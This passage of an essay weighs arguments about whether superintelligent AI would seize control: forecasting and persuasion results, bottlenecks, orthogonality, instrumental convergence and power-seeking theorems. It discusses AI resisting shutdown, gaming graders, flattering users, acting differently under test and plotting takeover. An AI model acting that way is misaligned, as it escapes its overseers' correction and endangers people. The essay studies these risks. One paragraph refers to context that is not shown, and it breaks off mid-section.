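| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
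| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Member of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyer or judge | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economist | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctor | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

If intelligence scores follow a bell curve, the average chief executive of a large company scores higher than about 80 percent of men, and the average doctor scores higher than about 88 percent. Yet the chief executive earns three times as much as the doctor. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent.

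The figures are weaker evidence against premise 3 than they seem. Among chief executives, scores rise steadily with company size. Boards also want someone who is energetic, experienced and good with people, and hardly anyone is exceptional in every respect, so the average for each trait will be moderate even if every trait matters. The test also can't identify the top 0.1 percent, because its scale stops at 9, only about two standard deviations above the mean. A reader of the essay also questioned the division into long-term and short-term jobs. Mathematicians may follow a plan for decades, as with the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, while many executives think about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

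Grace argues more broadly that intelligence is only one advantage among many. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but far from control of the world. She also points out that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. She thinks the argument depends on the assumption that a difference in intelligence will eventually outweigh any difference in money, reputation, allies and legal rights, and she knows of no reason to believe this.

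She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today, to show how much depends on other people. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. If someone twice as clever as any other human appeared in Bob's society, they would earn a larger share of the technology everybody else can buy, not technology twice as good. An AI's share would depend on whether people let it own property, hold a job or sign a contract.

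Defenders usually reply that humans are too similar for these comparisons to reveal what a much larger gap would do. Grace disputes this, using chess ratings to argue that the human range is wide. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, while the gap between an amateur and a program that moves at random may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800. But much of the gap between a champion and a beginner comes from years of practice, so it doesn't show that people's underlying abilities differ as much. Chess is also a single skill, and someone who is brilliant only at chess has no particular advantage in politics.

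Grace's comparison with corporations is harder to answer. Large companies have goals that differ from most people's, seek power, and can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning as premises 3 and 4, they should have taken control of the future by now. They cause plenty of problems, but laws and rival organisations have mostly kept them in check. Someone who fears AI more than companies has to name a relevant difference. The obvious one is that a company consists of people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order. A company also can't copy its best employee a million times. This answer is reasonable, but it means the danger depends on AI being easy to copy and able to work without human staff, as well as on its intelligence.

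### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, like Grace, don't think ability automatically brings control. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They expect capabilities to keep growing but think people can keep capability from turning into power, for instance by giving each system only the access its task requires. Grace adds that people can't easily check what an AI values, which is a reason to give an important job to someone else even if the AI would do it slightly better.

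This defence works only as long as people use it. A company that lets its AI act without waiting for approval may overtake one that requires approval. An AI that is good at finding security flaws may also get access that nobody gave it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines can far surpass people at everything. In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes several limits on human performance. Computers easily beat people at chess because people can't calculate enough, but he thinks most tasks aren't like chess. In medical research, for example, people lack knowledge of the world, which faster calculation doesn't supply.

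In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor apply this view to forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and to persuading people to act against their own interest. They believe that trained humans are already close to the limit of what is possible at both, and predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform them, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. Both abilities matter for premise 3, because someone who could foresee events and talk people into anything would need little else to gain control.

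### Results on forecasting

The prediction about forecasting looked safe when they made it. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores, where zero would mean that both sides did equally well:

| Period | Bot team's score against the professionals |
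|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is so small that if the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce one at least as large about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot.

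Other tests give similar results. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of people and bots entered, although Hindustan Times notes that the humans weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

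That comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the questions that AI systems face now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with superforecasters as they were in 2024. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.) Part of the test also uses questions from betting markets and similar sites and shows forecasters the current price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters tested did worse than this price and that none reliably beat it. On those questions, a forecaster who repeated the price would have done as well as the best humans and machines, so a tie between them is little evidence of which is better at discovering something the market doesn't know.

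Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction hasn't failed yet, because AI has matched trained humans but not clearly passed them. The bots went from far behind to roughly equal in about a year. Their scores should now level off slightly above zero if people really are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, but the prediction will fail if the bots keep gaining. Astral Codex Ten expects a decisive answer within two years.

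AI's progress in forecasting comes partly from thorough research. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies writes that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, it read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. He used to think that human judgment, formed by living in the world, would be hard to replace, but he now suspects that people often rely on judgment because a proper analysis would take them too long.

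Estimates of how much better forecasts could get are guesswork. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* makes three rough estimates by assuming that the next advance will be as large as some earlier one, such as the gap between the best human chess players and the best programs. By these estimates, if a market gives a 50 percent chance to an event that later happens, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54 and 62 percent.

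An advantage of that size can be valuable over many bets. A casino wins less than 52 percent of the bets on red or black at a European roulette table, and it makes a lot of money because people place so many. An AI that makes thousands of small investments could profit in the same way. But an attempt to seize power is more like a single large bet, and raising the chance of success from 50 to 62 percent would still leave a 38 percent chance of failure.

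Planning also requires predicting what would happen under different choices, which is a different skill from the one these contests measure. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer systems are probably better, but nobody has yet measured by how much. Nor has anyone shown how well they forecast several years ahead, let alone decades, because the Metaculus Cup covers only about four months.

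Humans and AIs are also both bad at forecasting events with little precedent. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that year.

### Results on persuasion

Barak and Edelman are sceptical about persuasion too. They say anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. One reader replied that dogs can't follow arguments, and that people can still train them over years to do remarkable things. Adults, who can follow arguments, are sometimes persuaded to join cults.

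Evidence from politics mostly favours the sceptics. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, concludes that people exaggerated the effect of AI on the 2024 elections. Voters are hard to reach and harder to persuade, and their circumstances and loyalties influence them more than anything an AI writes.

AI does better in conversation. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had volunteers debate either a person or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given some personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater about 64 percent of the time, excluding ties. The same year, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran a quiz that paid people for correct answers while a human or an AI tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer. The human persuaders earned bonuses for success, but the AI succeeded more often, including when it argued for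 wrong answers that cost the players money.

So an AI has already done better than humans at persuading people against their own interest. But the sums were small and the human persuaders weren't trained negotiators or confidence tricksters, so the result doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Nobody has shown that an AI can talk a careful official into something disastrous. An AI may not need to persuade people against their interest, because it can offer them money or a cure for their illness, which would make helping it in their interest, at least at first.

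### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an input or step that limits the whole result however much the others improve. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 80 thinking and 20 waiting for deliveries and tests. If a machine does the thinking 1,000 times faster, that part shrinks to about two hours, but the waiting still takes 20 days:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 5

The project goes only about five times as fast.

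In a 2024 essay on what powerful AI could achieve, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the main things that limit the returns to intelligence:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells divide and machines run at their own pace, however fast someone thinks about them.
- *Missing data.* Physicists have plenty of theories about particles but can't choose between them without more measurements.
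- *Complexity.* Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- *Human constraints.* Laws, habits and fears can hold back a technology that works, as they have with nuclear power.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. That would be about ten times the normal speed, which is a large increase but far below the thousandfold speed-up some people imagine.

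He also gives the usual reply, that intelligent agents find ways around bottlenecks over time. In the example above, a clever planner would work on shortening the waiting instead of thinking faster. If better planning cut the waiting from 20 days to 10, the project would go about ten times as fast as the original.

The Covid-19 vaccines show how work limited by testing and production can be sped up. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it in December. Nearly all the time in between went into testing and production. A vaccine normally takes years, but companies saved time by overlapping the stages of testing and by making doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Cleverness alone wasn't enough, because this also took a lot of public money and regulators who were willing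 to hurry.

The reply therefore holds when a slow step has a substitute and the planner can use it. Engineers can replace some crash tests with computer simulations because they already know how metal bends, but researchers can't reliably simulate a drug's side effects when nobody knows what causes them. When a person controls the step, a machine has to persuade, pay or deceive that person.

Many of the obstacles that slow honest companies matter less to a machine trying to seize power. Narayanan describes speed limits at every stage between an invention and its widespread use. Factories had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity, and self-driving cars took decades. These are good reasons to expect AI to change the economy slowly, but a machine wouldn't need customers or a safety certificate to disable a power grid. The need for secrecy would still slow it down, because it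 couldn't order large amounts of equipment or practise an attack at full scale without someone noticing.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Even if intelligence brings power, that power might go to many machines and companies at once. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared at the time.

Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could improve itself until it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson considered this very unlikely. He pointed out that farming and industry each made the world economy grow far faster, but no single farm or factory came to own everything. Britain industrialised first and became very powerful, but other countries copied its machines, bought its goods and hired its engineers.

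Hanson also believed that a mind's ability comes mostly from a huge number of useful pieces of knowledge, and only a little from grand insights about how to think. Companies can buy, copy or independently discover most of those pieces. A project that kept all its work secret would have to develop everything itself, like a country that refused to trade, and would fall behind those that shared. He therefore expected many firms to advance together, with the leader only slightly ahead.

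Yudkowsky replied that AI differs from a factory because it can work on its own design. Farmers didn't use their harvests to redesign their own brains. An AI that finds a better way of thinking can immediately use it to look for the next one, without publishing or selling anything. He also doubted that AI systems built in different ways could exchange parts of their minds as easily as firms exchange goods, and he pointed to the gap in power between humans and chimpanzees.

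Current AI partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky was closer on how much a few general methods could achieve, since one broad kind of training now produces systems that are good at very different tasks. But those systems are spread across many firms, as Hanson expected. On ForecastBench, xAI, Google DeepMind and a small company called Cassi AI all reached about the same level. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the bot that won September's Metaculus Cup. He estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Forecasting bots of this kind run on language models from the big AI companies, so anyone can pay to use a model that provides most of the ability and build the rest themselves.

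This shows that firms share what they choose to sell, but not how far ahead a company's unreleased systems are, or whether it would go on selling access if withholding its best model became more profitable.

Hanson's conclusion also depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast rivals can copy it. If ability doubles once a year, a company six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If ability doubles every month, a six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. Leads that have so far been harmless could therefore become decisive without getting longer, unless faster AI also helps rivals catch up sooner.

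## Whether AI would care about human values by default

A machine with a decisive lead would not threaten people if it cared about them. Premise 4 is that it would not share human values by default, meaning unless developers first solve some hard technical problems. Someone can therefore accept the premise and still hope for a good outcome.

### Possible goals and probable goals

The usual support for premise 4 is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. In Bostrom's examples, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means, which can serve any end. He allows a few exceptions.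 A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, and premise 4 makes a further claim about which ones people will probably build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum essay, argues that people who worry about AI often slide from one claim to the other. The name encourages this because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll by the essay's writer, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers that were only about what is possible.

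A common argument for premise 4 is that very few of the countless possible goals leave room for humans, so a goal picked at random would almost certainly be fatal. But developers don't pick goals at random. Nearly every Corolla that leaves the factory drives, even though a random arrangement of its atoms wouldn't. To support premise 4, one has to show that AI developers can't produce the goals they intend as reliably as carmakers produce working cars.

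Bostrom's one claim about likelihood was that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This was plausible when researchers expected to write goals in code, because a short program can calculate pi but nobody knows how to program kindness. It is less obvious for systems that learn from human writing. The forum essay gives other reasons to expect goals that are better than random. Almost no developers want to wipe out the world, and they may build limited services instead of agents with broad aims. An AI might even be unable to understand social behaviour well without acquiring some sense of social responsibility.

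### The spam filter that takes over the world

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor illustrates the danger with a deliberately silly example. Companies that sell spam filters are in an arms race with spammers until one side builds a superintelligence whose only goal is to minimise the number of spam emails in inboxes. It considers persuading people that spam makes everyone worse off, but some people are trolls, so it decides that the safest plan is to take control of the planet and kill everyone who might try to get spam past it.

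The filter may fully understand why people object to its plan, just as an introvert can understand why other people enjoy parties. But it chooses its actions only by how much spam will result, so the objections don't change what it does. It doesn't hate anyone and wouldn't go out of its way to hurt people, as a malicious machine would. An indifferent machine hurts people only when they are in its way or have something it can use, but for a machine with large enough plans that could be nearly always. The reviewer in The Argument mentions cases in which people aren't the target, such as a machine that uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere or produces a lot of waste heat.

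The filter also shows instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means:

- *Staying switched on.* A filter blocks nothing once somebody has turned it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it places no value on its own existence.
- *Keeping its goal.* It would also block nothing if engineers gave it a different job.
- *Becoming more intelligent.* A cleverer filter catches better-disguised spam.
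- *Gaining resources.* With more computers it can check more messages and protect itself better.

The list hardly changes if the goal is sand or digits of pi instead of spam, so someone who doesn't know a machine's final goal might still predict part of its behaviour.

Giving an AI a modest goal may not help much. People usually settle for a meal or a job that is good enough, but Gloor expects AI systems to be maximisers, which never settle. A maximiser that was 99.99 percent sure it had achieved its goal might use a whole galaxy's computing power to become 99.991 percent sure. Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can always recount them, and it will keep recounting as long as no other action serves its goal better.

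Bostrom also points out that these means have drawbacks. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An AI with reliable advisers might likewise have little use for more intelligence, and one surrounded by equally powerful rivals might find that more resources aren't worth what it would take to get them.

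Gloor's spam filter is dangerous because its only goal covers the whole world. An ordinary spam filter labels each message and stops. Gloor expects maximisers partly because a chess computer looks for the best move it can find, but a chess program such as Stockfish considers only legal moves. It doesn't try to win by buying more computers or drugging its opponent. Developers are now building agents that can take many more kinds of action, because such agents are useful. But a company that sells spam filters has no reason to give one goals about the next century.

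### From programmed goals to learned ones

In his 2015 list for MIRI, Soares had in mind a machine whose goals people had programmed. He said computers do exactly what people program them to do. If programmers told an extremely intelligent machine to carry out any plan that would rid the world of cancer, the shortest route might be to kidnap people for experiments and resist anyone who tried to change the program. In his view, compassion wouldn't appear automatically once a machine became capable enough, so programmers would have to put it in.

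The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. The story describes today's AI poorly, since someone who asks a chatbot to help cure cancer doesn't need to tell it not to kidnap anyone.

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had changed the argument. Kraus quotes their phrase that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". The two compare developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but know very little about how its DNA will affect its behaviour. They argue that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things, in the ordinary sense that Stockfish "wants" to win. Stockfish protects its queen and lays traps because this helps it win.

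They add that a system may come to want something different from what its trainers rewarded. Evolution favoured humans who survived and had children, but humans ended up craving ice cream and Doritos. A taste for sugar and fat was useful when both were scarce, and became a problem only when people could buy as much as they liked. Similarly, developers who reward honesty and helpfulness might produce a system that wants something else that merely coincided with them during training. A spam filter trained this way might not care about spam at all. It might instead want users not to complain, which it could achieve by killing them.

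This version is harder to refute because it doesn't depend on language models misunderstanding what people mean. A machine can understand a wish without sharing it. But the danger is also less certain than in the 2015 version, where it followed directly from the machine's instructions. If training produces goals that nobody chose, some of them may be harmless or even kind. Only evidence about training can show how bad they are likely to be.

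The reviewer in The Argument accepts that training often goes wrong. The chatbot Grok once called itself "MechaHitler", and OpenAI keeps adjusting how much ChatGPT flatters its users. But when she asks a chatbot to add 2 and 2, it answers 4 every time. Developers can therefore train some behaviours reliably but not others, and after reading the book, she was as unsure as before whether they could train an AI not to kill everyone.

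Comparisons with other technologies don't settle this either. Yudkowsky and Soares liken alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where a small mistake can be disastrous. They also draw a comparison with nuclear weapons, but Kraus notes that these developed from lethal explosives, whereas the predecessors of superintelligence have so far mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants.

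### Whether a superintelligence would reconsider its goal

A spam filter that kills everyone seems too foolish to be a superintelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021) turn this impression into an argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They say that people who fear AI use "intelligence" in two ways. When these people predict that a machine will escape human control, they mean general intelligence like a human's, only greater. When they say the machine could have any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

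Müller and Cannon argue that general intelligence includes the ability to think about goals and change them. An adult playing chess with a child may decide to let the child win, or stop the game to deal with something more important. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is superhuman at chess and harmless because it evaluates only positions and moves in the game. They argue that a machine able to reason about the world outside the game and recognize that power would help it win could also consider whether winning matters.

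Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go player. People who fear AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that it should kill all humans to improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to assume that it could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the machine could consider all of these thoughts and reject some as false. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If a machine cares only about winning at Go, by its standards nothing is more important than winning.

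The same applies when it asks whether another goal would be better, because it has to judge "better" by the goal it has now. A machine that wants paperclips will see that if it switched to protecting ecosystems, it would make fewer paperclips. Häggström thinks it would switch only in unusual cases. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the machine changed its goal, and promise to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it did. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper Helena Ward and Jen Semler wrote with a colleague, denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.)

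Häggström's reply works if the machine has one definite final goal that settles every choice. He admits some circularity here, because he assumes that such stable goals are possible. He thinks humans change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want, and that a superintelligence wouldn't be. But a system that learns from human writing may end up with a human-like mixture of motives, and thinking about them could strengthen either the decent ones or the others. Müller and Cannon haven't shown that the argument for AI risk is invalid, but they are right that a very intelligent machine need not be single-minded.

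Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, have another reason for hope. If cruelty is wrong in the same way that 7 is a prime number, a superintelligence might discover this and stop being cruel. Häggström points out that this requires three things to be true:

- *Moral realism.* There are moral truths.
- *Moral cognitivism, of the kind needed here.* Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
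- *Moral internalism, again of the kind needed.* Any such agent that learns them will act on them.

Philosophers dispute all three. Someone who gave each an even chance and treated them as independent would give all three together a one in eight chance. Intelligent psychopaths are some evidence against the last, because they seem to know what is wrong and do it anyway, though a moral realist could answer that they don't fully understand it.

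Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if every fully rational agent would follow the moral truth. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. This preference may well be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. A machine might likewise be an excellent planner but lack whatever makes other minds respond to moral truth.

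The moral truth might also be bad for humans. If pleasure were all that mattered, a superintelligence that followed this truth would want to turn all matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. According to Häggström, Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans and animals would keep the Milky Way and the machine could have the other galaxies. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome.

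Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the intermediate idea that a mind that thinks about its goals for long enough might end up with one of a few stable sets of values. Developers would then not need to specify human values exactly, but they would have to start the system close enough to a good set for its own thinking to take it there.

### What the mathematics of power-seeking shows

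In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to work out what would follow if a superintelligence's goals were random. He calls the superintelligence Sia and assigns each way the world could turn out a number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are drawn at random, independently of one another, and the draw favours no outcome. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is.

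If Sia has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either of them. Seizing a data centre or leaving it alone would be a coin toss. With three or more options, some acts become likelier than others. If the random numbers follow a bell curve, the expected utility of an act A varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of:

σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

σ (sigma) is the standard deviation for a single outcome, P_A(W) is the probability that act A leads to outcome W, and the sum covers all outcomes. If an act leads to one outcome for certain, the result is σ. If it leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability, the result is half of σ, because high and low numbers partly cancel out. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst.

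So Sia has a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping its current desires and towards acts that leave it more choices later, but none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as survival, resources or greater intelligence. The biases can be small. In one example with three options, Sia chooses them 38, 33 and 29 percent of the time. Gallow concludes that random goals give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

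He also warns against assuming that agents pursue whatever would be useful to them. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. A machine whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would take longer if it stopped to improve its own mind.

The weak point is the random draw, which treats two worlds that differ by one grain of sand as if they had nothing in common, whereas most goals give similar worlds similar value. The goal of filtering spam, for example, doesn't depend on the sand, and extra computers would help achieve it in almost all of those worlds. Goals like this could favour gathering resources much more strongly than Gallow's random ones do. In an online discussion, Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural way of spreading the probabilities,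 and asked critics which one they would use instead. That is a fair question, because anyone who says that "most goals" lead to power-seeking has to say how to count goals.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines two mathematical attempts to show that AI would seek power. In one, a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015), an agent can destroy something it values in one region of the universe to gain a unit of energy, then use that energy to create the same thing in another region. If the agent values each of these things at 1 where humans live and 5 elsewhere, it loses 1 and gains 5 with every transfer out of the human region, so it strips that region bare. Thorstad replies that designers could give the human region the higher value, and the agent would then strip the rest of the universe to benefit the human region. That is true of the model, but a trained language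 model has no single number for how much humans matter that its developers could simply raise.

Turner and colleagues (2021) count the ways of assigning rewards to the states an agent could be in. In a simplified example, an agent can let people switch it off, which puts it in one permanent state, or it can stay on and settle in any of nine others. One of those nine gets the highest reward in 90 percent of the ways to assign ten different rewards to the ten states. A patient agent would therefore usually do better by staying on.

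Thorstad answers by replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has a hundred states, most ways of assigning rewards favour going there. A sophisticated agent might realise that Dreamland's states are much the same, but in that case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour. If it wouldn't realise this, developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

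He also imagines someone who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffle the values of these four acts, most orderings rank a harmful act highest, but this is no reason to think that a decent person would harm her. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that agents have many goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. Power may be useful for nearly all of a machine's goals, but the machine would seize power from humanity only if it cared very little about the consequences.

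Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but says we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. For example, a fishing fleet gives power to someone who wants fish but is useless to someone who wants to prove theorems. The claim is better at predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, presumably because control of everything includes control of whatever they need. Premise 4 is therefore more worrying if premise 3 is also true, since an indifferent machine has more reason to take over when it is more likely to succeed.

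### Whether training passes on human values

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose discuss how companies actually train models, which theorems about random goals don't describe. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. Unlike parents, who can't see inside a child's head, developers can read every number in a model, and training adjusts those numbers to make the behaviour they reward more likely. The text that models learn from is also full of moral judgments, so Pope and Belrose expect a model to learn common human values before it can do anything very dangerous.

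Developers can read the numbers that make up a model without knowing what they mean, so they can't simply check whether it cares about human values. A model has to learn what people value in order to predict what they write, but this doesn't show that it cares, since a con artist knows what people value too. The knowledge may still make it easier to train a model to care, because developers only have to connect its behaviour with ideas it already has. Bostrom guessed that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into an AI than human values. The opposite may be true of language models, because they are trained on far more text about kindness than about counting sand.

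In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope also rejects the comparison between AI training and evolution. Evolution could change only people's genes, and each person then learned values over a lifetime, guided by crude signals such as pain and sweetness. Training changes what the model itself has learned. Evolution couldn't correct people's tastes when they invented ice cream, but developers who notice a bad habit can train the model out of it.

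Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can't safely run the most important test, which is whether an AI strong enough to take over would behave well. A weaker system might behave well for reasons that no longer apply once it is strong enough. They compare relying on earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus doubts there will be such a sharp break between AI that is safe to study and AI that nobody can stop. If ability grows gradually, developers may be able to learn from the failures of each generation before building the next.

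In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that nothing short of a catastrophe could test such a theory. If today's models behave badly, its defenders treat this as a warning, and if the models behave well, they say that it doesn't count. Barnett and his co-authors prefer to judge AI by how existing systems behave. (They founded Mechanize, a company that sells training environments for AI, so they have an interest in the answer.)

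Their complaint is a fair objection to near certainty of disaster, because untestable claims don't justify such confidence. It is a weaker objection to being worried, because some failures appear only at full scale. The 2025 argument also includes the prediction that training current systems to succeed will give them motives their trainers didn't intend.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that power-seeking AI is a serious danger, but he doesn't think AI systems need human-like motives to be safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he accepts that trained systems may have quite alien motives. It may be enough if they follow instructions and don't try to seize power in the situations they actually face. Most people trust their accountant not to empty their bank account, even though they wouldn't want the accountant to rule the world. Similarly, a spam filter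 with bizarre motives would be safe if it always refused to act outside the inbox.

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that it is very hard to make sure a machine always refuses. It has to refuse even in situations unlike any in training, including those in which it could win, and a single failure might be permanent. Still, this is a smaller task than teaching a machine everything people value, and developers can work on it before anyone agrees on what human values are.

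### How current models behave

Thorstad cites good evidence that existing systems can reproduce a wide range of humanlike moral judgments. This supports Pope and Belrose's claim that models learn what people value. The evidence doesn't show that models care about those values, and their behavior is a better test of that than their statements about right and wrong.

Because all the versions came from the same run, the extra training is the likely cause. Presumably nobody wanted a model that would put its grader ahead of its users, so this fits Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction. But the motive is less alien than they expect, since many students also care more about the exam than the subject. The motive reflects poor training more than indifference to human welfare.

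Gloor's filter knows that it is killing people and carries on because their deaths don't count in its plans. The chatbots' failures look more like the result of poor training. It is hard to see what goal a chatbot would advance by threatening a reporter, and some chatbots treated people in distress well. These cases show that developers can't yet make chatbots behave well reliably, which is worrying, but they don't show that the models are pursuing strange goals of their own.

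ChatGPT's flattery is closer to the unintended motives that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. OpenAI wants customers to love the product without believing they are geniuses, but a model that has learned to please people may not make this distinction. But the motive is less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, since many students also care more about pleasing the examiner than about the subject.

A model could also do serious harm through recklessness. Suppose testers tell it that it is in a simulation but have mistakenly connected it to the internet, and it ignores signs that the systems it is breaking into are real. It would be like a stunt driver who believes the street is closed for filming and keeps speeding when ordinary cars appear. He doesn't want to hit anyone, but he isn't trying very hard to find out whether he might. To tell such a model from an indifferent one, the testers would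 have to know what it would do if it were sure the systems were real.

Resistance to being switched off would be more direct evidence of instrumental convergence. 80,000 Hours' reading list *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues called *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (frontier LLMs are the most advanced large language models). The spam filter example predicts the finding in the title, because a model can't finish a task once somebody has turned it off. But a model with no wider plans could behave the same way if training had given it a habit of finishing tasks. And if only some advanced models resist, intelligence doesn't inevitably lead to resistance.

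Good behaviour doesn't prove that a model has good values, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Kraus notes that Yudkowsky and Soares weren't worried about any system that existed when they wrote their book. If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, a more capable one with the same values could be dangerous.

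## How long influence lasts, compared with other problems

Alexander the Great conquered an empire that reached from Greece to India, but his generals broke it up soon after he died. A superintelligence that won control of the world but soon lost it could likewise matter little in the long run. The argument therefore needs premise 5, that the machines' control would last.

Gloor expects a superintelligence's goals to outlast any reform or institution. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he calls AI "the ultimate lever through which to influence the future."

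### Half-lives

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose influence fades like a radioactive element, which loses half of what is left in every half-life:

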